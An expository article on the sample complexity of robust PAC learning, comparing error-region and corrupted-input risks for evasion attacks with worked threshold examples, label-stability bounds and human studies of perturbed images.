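# How many examples PAC learning needs under evasion attacks: error-region risk and corrupted-input risk compared

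## What are the two ways of scoring an evasion attack?

A classifier is a function that gives each input a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Learning algorithms build classifiers from labelled examples, and learning theory studies how many examples they need. An evasion attack is a small change made to an input after training to make the classifier mislabel it. In a well-known example from 2013, Szegedy and colleagues changed the pixels in a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the original correctly labelled the altered version "ostrich". Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, traces research on the problem back to work on spam filters from 2004.

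A classifier's error under attack can be defined in two ways, because the original input and the altered one each have a true label. The two labels are usually the same, but when they differ, we have to choose which one counts as correct. The number of training examples a learner needs depends heavily on that choice. If the original input's label is correct, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved this within weeks of each other. If the altered input's label is correct, some easy problems need a number of examples exponential in the dimension of the input, as Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) showed in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*.

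### Learning without an adversary

Both results extend probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown function c, the concept, gives every input its true label, 0 or 1. The learner knows a class of functions that contains c but does not know which member c is. It receives m inputs, drawn independently from some distribution D, together with their true labels, and outputs a hypothesis h. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from c(x) on a fresh input x from D. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), h must have error at most ε ("approximately correct"). The δ allows for the chance that the random sample is very unrepresentative. The smallest m that meets this requirement is the sample complexity.

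Thresholds on a line are a simple first example. The inputs are numbers, and c labels x with 1 if x is at or above some cutoff t, and with 0 otherwise. The learner puts its own cutoff at the smallest example with label 1. This guess is never below t, so all the errors lie between t and the guess. We can mark off a strip that starts at t and runs upwards until it holds probability ε. If at least one training example lands in the strip, the error is at most ε. All m examples miss the strip with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm), so m = ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough. For an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence, that is 300 examples. This guarantee holds for every distribution D, as long as training and test inputs both come from D. Guarantees of this kind are called distribution-free.

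Richer classes need more data, and the usual measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1 because a single point can get either label, but with two points no threshold gives 1 to the left one and 0 to the right one. Straight lines that split the plane into a 0 side and a 1 side have d = 3. They can produce all eight labellings of the corners of a triangle, but any four points have some labelling that no line can produce.

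The sample complexity of ordinary PAC learning is of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

No learner can beat this by more than a constant factor. Any rule that picks a member of the class consistent with all the examples needs at most an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the first term. Hanneke removed that factor in 2016 with a learner that takes a majority vote over several hypotheses. The vote may fall outside the class, which makes the learner improper; a proper learner has to output a member of the class. This distinction affects the amount of data needed much more under attack than in ordinary learning, where it hardly matters.

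All of this assumes the realizable setting, where some function in the class labels everything correctly. In the agnostic setting, which doesn't make this assumption, the learner's error only has to come within ε of the best function's error, and the ε in the denominator of the sample bound becomes ε².

### What the adversary may do

A poisoning attack tampers with the training examples before the learner produces its hypothesis h. An evasion attack leaves the training examples alone and alters the test input. In the formal model of Diochnos and colleagues, a poisoning attacker may use full knowledge of the distribution D and the target concept c. An evasion attacker may also use h, because the learner has already chosen it. The two risks compared here both score evasion attacks, so the learner always trains on clean data.

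Calling a change small requires a way to measure distance. For strings of n bits, the usual choice is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. For example, 10110 and 10011 are at distance 2. For vectors of real numbers, it is often the Euclidean (straight-line) distance, though work on images frequently uses the largest change to any one pixel. The adversary's budget b is the furthest it may move an input, and the ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance b of x. With 100 bits and a budget of only 2, the ball around any string already contains 5,051 strings, and a robust classifier has to handle all of them.

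### The definitions, and a misplaced threshold

Error-region risk is the probability that the ball around a random input contains a point that h labels wrongly:

$$R_E(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists z\in \mathrm{ball}(x):\ h(z)\neq c(z)\big).$$

Error-region risk is named after the error region, the set of inputs on which h and c disagree. The adversary wins if it can move x into that set.

Corrupted-input risk is the probability that the ball contains a point whose label under h differs from the true label of the point the adversary started from:

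$$R_C(h,c)=\Pr_{x\sim D}\big(\exists z\in \mathrm{ball}(x):\ h(z)\neq c(x)\big).$$

The formulas differ only in that error-region risk uses c(z) where corrupted-input risk uses c(x). With a budget of zero, the ball contains only x, so both risks equal the ordinary error. With a larger budget, neither risk can be lower than the ordinary error, because the adversary can always leave x unchanged.

Suppose inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the true cutoff is 0.50, the learner puts its cutoff at 0.52, and the budget is 0.05. The error region runs from 0.50 to 0.52, so the ordinary error is 2%.

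The test input 0.46 has true label 0, but the adversary can move it to 0.505, where the true label is 1 and h still answers 0. This input therefore counts as an error under R_E. It does not count as one under R_C, because the adversary can push it no higher than 0.51, and h answers 0, the original input's true label, at every point up to there.

The two risks can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the learner has found the cutoff exactly, so that h = c, and the adversary moves the test input 0.48 to 0.51. Then h outputs 1, the correct label for 0.51. This is not an error under R_E, but it is under R_C, because the label of 0.48 was 0.

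The table below shows the results of the same calculations for a few hypotheses. The last column uses a third definition, prediction-change risk, which is the probability that the ball contains a point z with h(z) ≠ h(x).

| Hypothesis | Ordinary error | R_E | R_C | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.50 (exactly right) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cutoff at 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
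| Cutoff at 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cutoff at 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Always answers 0 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |

In the table, R_E jumps from zero for a perfect hypothesis to over 10% for one whose cutoff is off by a thousandth, because every input less than 0.05 from the error region can be moved into it, however small the region is. Random examples only narrow the true cutoff down to the gap between two neighbouring examples. So unless a learner happens to guess the cutoff exactly, its R_E on this problem stays above 0.10 however many examples it sees. R_C doesn't jump this way, since it is 0.10 for any cutoff within 0.05 of the true one. But it is never lower than 0.10, so even a perfect classifier is scored as failing 10% of the time.

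Prediction-change risk does not depend on the true labels. A classifier that always answers 0 gets a perfect score even if it is wrong half the time. So the definition is informative only for accurate classifiers, on inputs whose true labels do not change nearby.

### Where the definitions came from

The corrupted-input view goes back to *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs* (Feige, Mansour and Schapire, 2015). In its example, a company decides from recorded attributes which employees deserve a bonus, and a manager who wants to reward friends rounds up their hours and exaggerates their part in a finished project. The right decision is the one that fits the real employee, so the loss compares h(z) with the label of the uncorrupted x. Each input has a limited list of corrupted versions, which the learner knows, and the model uses no distance between inputs. Hanneke and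 Shaeiri also allow an arbitrary set of perturbations for each input, with the ball as a special case.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, carried the idea into deep learning. They posed training as a contest: choose the network's parameters θ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big(\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big),$$

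where L is the training loss, S is the set of allowed perturbations and δ, in this formula only, is a perturbation. The input moves to x + δ while the label y stays put, and that is what makes it a corrupted-input risk. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. Training a network this way goes by the name of adversarial training.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used the error-region idea before it had a name. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, they trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. They then searched for mistakes starting from random points, staying on the same sphere so that the true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake they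 found was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They measured the probability that a random point falls in the error set and the average distance to that set. R_E is the probability that a random point lies within distance b of the set.

In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed that papers on adversarial examples were comparing h(z) with three different things, and named the resulting definitions error region, corrupted instance and prediction change. They credited Gilmer and colleagues with using the error-region definition implicitly and placed Szegedy's work under prediction change. They argued for the error region as the default because it alone guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. They also mentioned a stricter hybrid from Suggala and colleagues, which requires h(z) to differ from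 both c(x) and c(z).

A year later, *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) called the error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball" and the corrupted-input risk "constant-in-the-ball". The names describe what h must do to score zero. It must match c exactly throughout the ball under the first risk, and give every point in the ball the centre's label under the second.

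| Risk | Label that h(z) has to match | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Error-region, R_E | c(z) | exact-in-the-ball |
| Corrupted-input, R_C | c(x) | corrupted-instance, constant-in-the-ball |
| Prediction-change | h(x) | none in common use |

Many papers use no qualifier. "Robust risk" in Montasser's paper and "robust error" in Hanneke and Shaeiri's both mean R_C, while "adversarial risk" in the 2019 paper by Diochnos and colleagues means R_E. Two theorems about different quantities can therefore seem to contradict each other.

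R_C is much more common than R_E, partly because a learner can compute it on its own training set, where each example comes with the one true label the formula needs. R_E also needs the true labels of all the neighbours. In the threshold example, a learner with the training input 0.46 and its label 0 cannot tell whether answering 0 at 0.505 is a mistake, because it has not been given the label of 0.505. R_C also remains defined when there is no function c and labels are partly random. Gourdeau and colleagues object that a hypothesis identical to the truth can have positive risk under R_C, as the 10% in the first row of the table shows, and they chose to work with R_E.

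All three definitions depend on whether a bad point exists in the ball, not on whether an attacker could find it. Diochnos and colleagues state that their adversary knows h, c and D completely and has unlimited computing power, and that finding the bad point might be infeasible in practice. Finding the nearest error is computationally intractable in general, so Gilmer and colleagues used a standard gradient-based search in their experiments. A successful attack proves that a bad point exists, but any such search can miss one, so a failed attack proves very little and the measured attack rate is a lower bound on the risk.

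### Two meanings of "realizable"

In ordinary learning, a problem is realizable if some function in the class has zero error. Defining realizability with a different risk changes the assumption.

Under R_E, if c belongs to the class, then h = c still has zero risk for any budget and any distribution, because its error region is empty and an adversary cannot push an input into it. When Diochnos and colleagues prove that a learner cannot get R_E near zero without a huge sample, they therefore conclude that the result also covers the agnostic setting, where the benchmark is the best function in the class, because that function has zero risk.

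Under R_C, realizability is a real restriction on the data. In the earlier example with the uniform distribution and the cutoff at 0.50, each input between 0.40 and 0.50 can be paired with the input exactly 0.10 above it. The two have opposite true labels, and the adversary can move both to the midpoint between them. Whatever h answers at the midpoint, it is wrong about one of the two. So at least half of the inputs between 0.40 and 0.60 count as errors, and no function, inside the class or outside it, gets R_C below 0.10. Feige and colleagues found that, in their finite setting, the adversary's best strategy corresponds to a largest possible matching of this kind, which pairs inputs of opposite label that the adversary can turn into the same corrupted input.

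The problem becomes realizable under R_C only if the distribution changes. If there are no inputs between 0.45 and 0.55, the adversary can no longer move any input across the cutoff, so the true function has zero R_C. Montasser calls this situation robustly realizable, and Hanneke and Shaeiri likewise define their realizable setting as one where the best R_C in the class is zero. Gourdeau describes it geometrically, as two sets of inputs, one for each label, that still do not meet after each is expanded by b.

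A guarantee for the realizable case thus covers different problems depending on the risk. For thresholds under the uniform distribution, with a budget of 0.05, a realizable-case theorem about R_C does not apply, because its assumption fails. An agnostic theorem about R_C does apply, and bounds the risk by 0.10 + ε. A PAC guarantee under R_E would have to bound the risk by ε with the same class and examples.

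## When do the two risks agree, and do images meet the condition?

In the threshold example, the two risks disagreed only about inputs near the cutoff, where a small move changes the true label. They must agree on any input x that has label stability, meaning that c gives every point in the ball around x the same label. Then c(z) equals c(x) for every z in the ball, so "h(z) differs from c(z)" and "h(z) differs from c(x)" are the same condition on z. The input x counts as an error under both risks if some z in the ball meets this condition, and under neither otherwise. This holds for any hypothesis h and any number of labels.

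Most problems contain some inputs without label stability. The unstable mass, η, is the probability that a random input is one of them. Each risk is the average of a loss that is 0 or 1 at every input, and the two losses can differ only at unstable inputs, so

$$|R_E-R_C|\le\eta.$$

A second bound comes from asking what h can do at an unstable x. To avoid an error there under R_E, h must match c throughout the ball. But c takes a second label somewhere in that ball, so h takes it too, and that is an error under R_C. Every unstable input therefore costs h an error under at least one of the risks:

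$$R_E+R_C\ge\eta.$$

With the uniform distribution, the cutoff at 0.50 and a budget of 0.05, the unstable inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.55, so η is 0.10. The exactly correct classifier has R_E = 0 and R_C = 0.10, which meets both bounds with equality. If the learner's cutoff is 0.52 instead, the risks are only 0.02 apart, because most of the unstable inputs count as errors under both.

If η is 1%, a classifier with an R_C of 5% has an R_E between 4% and 6%, so the choice of definition hardly matters. If η is 20%, the same classifier has an R_E between 15% and 25%, so a low R_C guarantees a high R_E. More training data can't change η, which depends only on c, the distribution and the budget. If η is zero, any guarantee about R_C also holds for R_E, with the same number of examples.

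### Why people expect images to qualify

In 2018 Diochnos and colleagues called label stability "truth proximity". They thought it reasonable for images that look alike to people, but warned that it does not hold in general. In 2019 Diochnos and colleagues wrote that the two risks are equal for practical distributions such as images or voice, because small enough changes usually leave a person's judgment unchanged. In this argument c is human judgment, so an altered picture keeps its true label if nobody would read it differently.

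Researchers choose budgets with the stability of true labels in mind. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as ship and dog. Its most common budget, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), is 8/255, which lets the adversary shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training, uses the same budget for most of its datasets but cuts it to 3/255 for the grayscale images of TissueMNIST, partly to avoid changing their true labels by accident. Choosing a budget with this aim does not guarantee that the true labels stay the same.

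The argument also assumes that c has a value at every point of the ball, but a dataset labels only the images it contains. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the ball of radius 8/255 around it can contain 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Label stability is a claim about all of these images, although a camera would produce almost none of them.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explicitly assume a labelling oracle that labels every possible image as humans would, with an extra answer for images that nobody can label. They add that people can agree on labels for many images that have probability zero under the data distribution.

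The definition of η depends on whether "unrecognisable" counts as a true label. If it does, one unrecognisable picture in the ball makes x unstable, and a classifier that always names a class must be wrong about that picture under R_E. If it doesn't, x is unstable only when the ball contains a picture that people assign to another class. Tramèr and colleagues count only pictures that people assign to another class.

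A person can notice that a picture of a frog is grainy and still recognize the frog. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey that asked people whether images had been perturbed. Its example of a highly perturbed image used 8/255, the standard budget, so we can't assume people won't notice changes of that size.

### Distances between sampled images

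If images of dogs and ships are far apart in pixel space, it seems that a small budget cannot turn one into the other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. They used four datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (photographs from some of ImageNet's classes). The table gives the smallest of these distances. Distance here is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 8/255 is about 0.031.

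| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images: a duplicate pair with two different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two noisy images. *OCCAM* (2024) reports a similar check on Tiny ImageNet, which found four duplicates with different labels among 40,000 images. It also found the classes well separated, but it measured distances between neural network features, and those distances don't convert into pixel budgets.

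Every distance in the table is more than twice the budget, so the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap, and a classifier can have an R_C of zero on these samples. Yang and colleagues constructed one that does by giving each input the label of the nearest class.

There are two gaps in the inference that η is close to zero as well. The smaller one is that Yang and colleagues measured images in datasets, and they say that their results do not imply perfect robustness on the underlying distribution. Close pairs must still be rare, because none of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images lies within 0.21 of a training image from another class. By the same calculation as for the strip in the threshold example, the chance that a fresh image lies that close is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

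The larger gap is that these distances are between sampled images, while label stability depends on the distance from an image to the nearest picture *of any kind* that a person would label differently. If every image in a sample is label-stable, any two with different labels must be more than 2b apart, because otherwise the picture halfway between them would lie in both balls and need both labels. A close pair would therefore have shown that some sampled image isn't label-stable, but the absence of close pairs doesn't show that they all are. The measurements give a lower bound of practically zero on η and no upper bound.

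### Perturbations that change what people see

An upper bound on η would require searching the whole ball around each image with human judges, which is infeasible. Researchers can instead look inside the ball for pictures whose label differs from the original's. As with attacks on a classifier, only a success is conclusive, so the results are again lower bounds on η, but much more informative ones.

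Tramèr and colleagues did this for MNIST. Their program took a test digit, found the closest training digit of another class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the test digit towards it as far as the budget allowed. One author also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

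| Change allowed | Digits that changed label, by program | Digits that changed label, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |

In the last row, the successful attacks changed a median of 25 pixels out of 784.

R_C and R_E can differ widely even when the data are separated. At a budget of 0.3, MNIST passes the separation test because 0.737 is more than twice 0.3, but at least a fifth of the digits in the experiment were unstable. On such data, the classifier that Yang and colleagues constructed would have an R_C of zero and, by the second bound above, an R_E of at least 21%.

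Something close to this happened with a real network. An earlier paper proved that its network kept the original label on at least 87% of MNIST test digits under every change of up to 0.4. The proof is correct and caps R_C at 13%. Since η is about 88%, R_E must be at least 75%. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the network on fifty digits that one person had altered by hand, it disagreed with the human labels on 88% of them. The sample is small, but the effect is far too large for that to matter.

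MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are large, however. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The team trained a network that correctly classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images under a standard suite of attacks, a record at the time. Three team members and GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. The team called an altered image valid if two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. 727 of the images were invalid. In 39% of these, about 280, the network and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

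So η on CIFAR-10 appears to be at least 2.8% if only a change to another class counts, and at least 7.3% if unrecognisable pictures count too. Both figures may be too low, because the attacks were designed to fool the network rather than people, and nobody examined the balls around the 7,371 images on which the attacks failed. On the other hand, the judges also misread some of the unaltered originals, so the attack does not account for all 727 cases. There were also only four judges, three of them from the team itself, so I trust the order of magnitude more than the exact percentages.

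*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) reports the same effect with a different network. A lecture audience saw two attacked images, both within 8/255 of the originals, and chose from a short list of classes. Most people took the altered house for a road and the altered sea for a mountain, as the network had. Two images are only anecdotal evidence, but the result is consistent with the CIFAR-10 figures.

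On larger photographs, the results of a search depend heavily on the network that guides it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered Restricted ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, with changes of Euclidean length up to 30, and asked people to sort them into nine categories after seeing each one for 200 milliseconds. Changes guided by an ordinary network hardly affected people's answers, but when an adversarially trained network guided them, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. The researchers could also choose the new category in advance, and people then picked it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

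A search using only the ordinary network would have suggested that human judgment is stable at this budget. Adversarially trained networks work better for this search but are still imperfect. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two proposed classes. On the images generated to make it disagree with another model, each classifier predicted individual answers at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of the other participants predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The images were newly generated rather than altered photographs, so the results don't measure η. But they show that robust networks place class boundaries differently from people, so a search guided by one can miss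 label changes that people would see.

### Which datasets and budgets qualify

According to Gourdeau, label stability generally holds in CIFAR-10 because classes such as boats and dogs are well separated. It may not hold in MNIST, where a few strokes can turn a three into an eight and some digits could be either a one or a seven.

The measurements support only part of this. Ambiguous originals are rare in MNIST. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, all the judges agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. How we measure the change matters more. MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, so a budget of 0.1 per pixel cannot add or erase a stroke, and in that sense they are further apart than CIFAR-10 photographs. If the budget instead limits the *number* of altered pixels, as Hamming distance does for strings of bits, a small budget is enough to change a few strokes, and more than half the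 digits are unstable. CIFAR-10 also has pairs of classes much closer than boats and dogs. In one of the altered images that Bartoldson and colleagues print, people no longer see the original horse.

| Dataset and budget | Evidence on η | Do R_E and R_C agree? |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | no label changes in these studies | probably, closely |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | at least 21% | no |
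| MNIST, 0.4 per pixel | at least 37%, and 88% by hand | no |
| MNIST, about 25 pixels | at least 55% | no |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | at least roughly 3% to 7% | only roughly |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | label changes only at larger budgets | plausibly, but unproven |

On ImageNet, Reznik and colleagues used classifiers trained for a budget of 4/255, which is also the budget of the main public ranking. At 224 by 224 pixels, a change within this budget has a Euclidean length of at most about 6, a fifth of what Gaziv and colleagues allowed. Other examples also exceed the standard budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, and in their own work they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a Euclidean change of 19. Small objects are especially exposed because covering one up takes little total change.

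Whether rough agreement between the two risks is good enough for CIFAR-10 depends on the error rate. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested failed on 26% of images under R_C. Its answer matched what most of the judges saw in about 3 of those 26 percentage points, a small share of the total. The difference matters more for a PAC guarantee with ε set to 1%. If η is 3% or more, a classifier that meets this target under R_C must have an R_E of at least 2%, however many examples it learned from.

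## How differently do they score the same classifier when labels change nearby?

When most inputs lack label stability, the bounds |R_E − R_C| ≤ η and R_E + R_C ≥ η constrain the two risks very little. If every input has a neighbour with a different true label, η is 1, and one risk can be 0 while the other is 1. This can happen even when the inputs are bit strings and the adversary can flip only one bit.

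Suppose the true label of a string is its first bit, but the distribution only produces strings that start with 0. A classifier that always answers 0 has an R_C of 0, because every original label is 0 and no flip changes the answer. Its R_E is 1, because the adversary can flip the first bit of any string, which changes the true label to 1 while the classifier still answers 0.

For the opposite extreme, let the true label be the parity of the string, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Every flip changes the true label. A classifier that computes parity has an R_E of 0. Its R_C is 1, because after a flip its answer is right for the new string and therefore wrong for the old one.

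So without information about η, a guarantee about one risk implies nothing about the other. Gourdeau and colleagues call the two risks incomparable, as do Diochnos and colleagues in their 2019 paper.

### The truth can score worse than a constant

The true concept c always has an R_E of zero. Its R_C is η, because it fails under R_C at every unstable input and nowhere else. If η is large, a classifier that ignores its input can have a lower R_C than c.

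*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) gives the smallest example, a distribution over two equally likely inputs that have opposite labels and are less than b apart. The adversary can turn either input into the other, so the true labeling has an R_C of 1. A constant classifier is wrong about only one of them and has an R_C of 1/2, which is the best possible. The most accurate classifier and the one with the lowest R_C therefore disagree on half of all inputs, so no learner can converge to both.

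Parity behaves the same way when all strings are equally likely. The true function has an R_C of 1, and a constant function has an R_C of 1/2. No function has an R_C below 1/2, because each string and the one that differs from it only in the first bit form a two-input problem like the one above.

The effect is less extreme for a monotone conjunction, which labels a string 1 if k particular bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. With uniform bits, the label is 1 with probability 1/2^k. One flip can change the label if all k bits are 1 or if exactly one of them is 0, so the truth has

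$$R_C(c,c)=\frac{k+1}{2^k}.$$

The constant 0 is wrong only on strings whose original label is 1, so its R_C is 1/2^k. For k = 5, that is 0.031, compared with 0.188 for the truth. Gourdeau proves that the constant 0 has a lower R_C than the truth for every nonconstant monotone conjunction. A larger budget widens the gap. For k = 5, the truth's R_C rises to 0.50 with two flips and 0.81 with three, while the constant's stays at 0.031.

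A half-space shows the same thing for real-valued inputs. Let the n coordinates of x be independent standard normal variables, and let c be 1 on one side of a hyperplane through the origin and 0 on the other. In any dimension, the signed distance from x to the hyperplane is itself a standard normal variable. The truth fails under R_C when this distance is at most b in size, so

$$R_C(c,c)=2\Phi(b)-1,$$

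where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below b. In 10,000 dimensions a typical input has length 100, so a budget of 3 is a change of only 3%, yet it gives the truth an R_C of 0.997.

| Problem and budget | R_E of the truth | R_C of the truth | R_E of the constant 0 | R_C of the constant 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, one flip | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Conjunction of 5 bits, one flip | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 | 0.031 |
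| Half-space, b = 1 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.5 |
| Half-space, b = 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.5 |
| Half-space, b = 3 | 0 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.5 |

Some wrong classifiers that are not constant also have a lower R_C than the truth. Suppose a learner moves the hyperplane a distance b into the side with label 1. The adversary can no longer push any input with label 0 across it, and only the inputs with label 1 that lie within 2b of the true boundary fail. The R_C is then Φ(2b) − 1/2. For b = 1 this is 0.48, lower than the truth's 0.68 and the constant's 0.5, but the classifier mislabels 34% of unaltered inputs.

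### The same learned classifier under both risks

In 2018 Diochnos and colleagues measured the difference for learned classifiers. The inputs were uniformly random 100-bit strings, and the targets were monotone conjunctions of 1 to 100 variables. The learner, Find-S, starts with the conjunction of all 100 variables, which outputs 1 only for the string of 100 ones. For each training example with label 1, it drops every variable that is 0 in that example, because the target cannot contain it.

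The researchers gave Find-S 7,232 examples, enough to guarantee an ordinary error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. For each of 30 target sizes, they ran it 500 times with new targets and new examples. They used 10,000 fresh inputs per run to estimate the average number of flips between a random input and the nearest error of each kind.

For targets of 20 or more variables, the nearest corrupted-input error was about 50 flips away. The distance to the error region was only about half the target's size, or 10 flips for a target of 20 variables.

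The reason is that examples with label 1 are extremely rare for such targets. A random string satisfies a conjunction of 20 variables with probability of about one in a million, so there is less than a 1% chance that even one of the 7,232 examples does. Find-S almost always receives only examples with label 0 and outputs the conjunction it started with. This classifier is excellent by ordinary error, because it misclassifies only about one string in a million.

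To cause a corrupted-input error on a string with label 0, the adversary has to make the classifier answer 1. This requires all 100 bits to be 1, so the adversary has to flip about 50 zeros in a random string. To reach the error region, the adversary only has to set the target's 20 bits to 1 while leaving a zero somewhere else. About half of those 20 bits are already 1, so ten flips are usually enough.

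The risks themselves differ even more. Diochnos and colleagues prove that R_E reaches 1 once the budget exceeds the size of the smaller of the two conjunctions, target and hypothesis. If the target has 20 variables and the hypothesis has all 100, a budget of 21 is enough to make the classifier fail on every input under R_E. At the same budget, R_C is still about one in a million, because random strings with 21 or fewer zeros are much rarer than that.

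The order reverses for targets of up to 8 variables. Find-S identified these targets exactly, so no number of flips could reach an error region, but about four flips were enough to cause a corrupted-input error for a target of 8 variables.

The gap also depends on the learner. Diochnos and colleagues tested a second algorithm, whose conjunctions never used more than 8 variables. For targets of 20 or more variables, the two distances were nearly the same. The adversary can make this classifier answer 1 just by setting those few variables to 1, and the resulting string almost never satisfies the much longer target, so the answer is wrong for both the original and the altered string.

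### What each risk is good for

The 20 variables could be conditions for a loan that a bank should give to anyone who meets all of them. An applicant who lacks ten conditions may then fulfil them. The right answer is now yes, but the classifier from Find-S still outputs no, and R_E counts this as an error. Another applicant may forge ten documents instead. The right answer is still no, which is what the classifier outputs. R_C covers only this second case. So the choice of risk depends on whether the adversary changes the facts or only the record of them.

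The choice of risk also affects what a learner can measure, since only R_E needs true labels throughout each ball. A request for the true label of a chosen input is called a membership query, and a learner that has only random examples cannot make one.

With 10,000 fresh labelled inputs, a learner can estimate its corrupted-input risk R_C to within 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. If it uses the same estimate for the error-region risk R_E, the margin is wider by η, and estimating η also requires labels throughout the balls.

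For real-valued inputs, a ball contains infinitely many points, so the learner can't check them one by one. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this makes it unclear how to evaluate either risk in general, even with membership queries. Some classifiers have enough structure to make R_C easy to evaluate. For a half-space, the learner only has to check that the input is on the correct side of the hyperplane and more than b away from it.

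Diochnos and colleagues argue in their 2018 paper that what a risk means and how to compute it are separate questions. On this view, R_C can estimate R_E without replacing it as the definition. The estimate works well when η is small but fails completely for parity.

Gourdeau describes a further difference that appears when the budget is very large. If the adversary may flip all n bits, a constant function has the lowest R_C, while an R_E of zero requires h to equal c on every string. A low R_C therefore guarantees that answers are stable, while a low R_E guarantees that they are correct.

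### Does robustness conflict with accuracy?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that a classifier sometimes has to give up accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist attacks. The proof uses a simple distribution and the corrupted-input definition.

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 95%. The other N features are weak, and each is normally distributed with variance 1 and a small mean that has the same sign as y. If that mean is 3y/√N, each weak feature is nearly useless by itself, but the sign of their average equals y 99.9% of the time.

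The adversary may change every feature by 6/√N. With 10,000 weak features, that is only 0.06, too small to reverse the strong feature. But it moves the mean of the weak features from 3y/√N to −3y/√N, so they look exactly like the weak features of the opposite label.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with at least 1 − δ accuracy on clean inputs has at most pδ/(1 − p) accuracy under attack. For p = 95%, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack.

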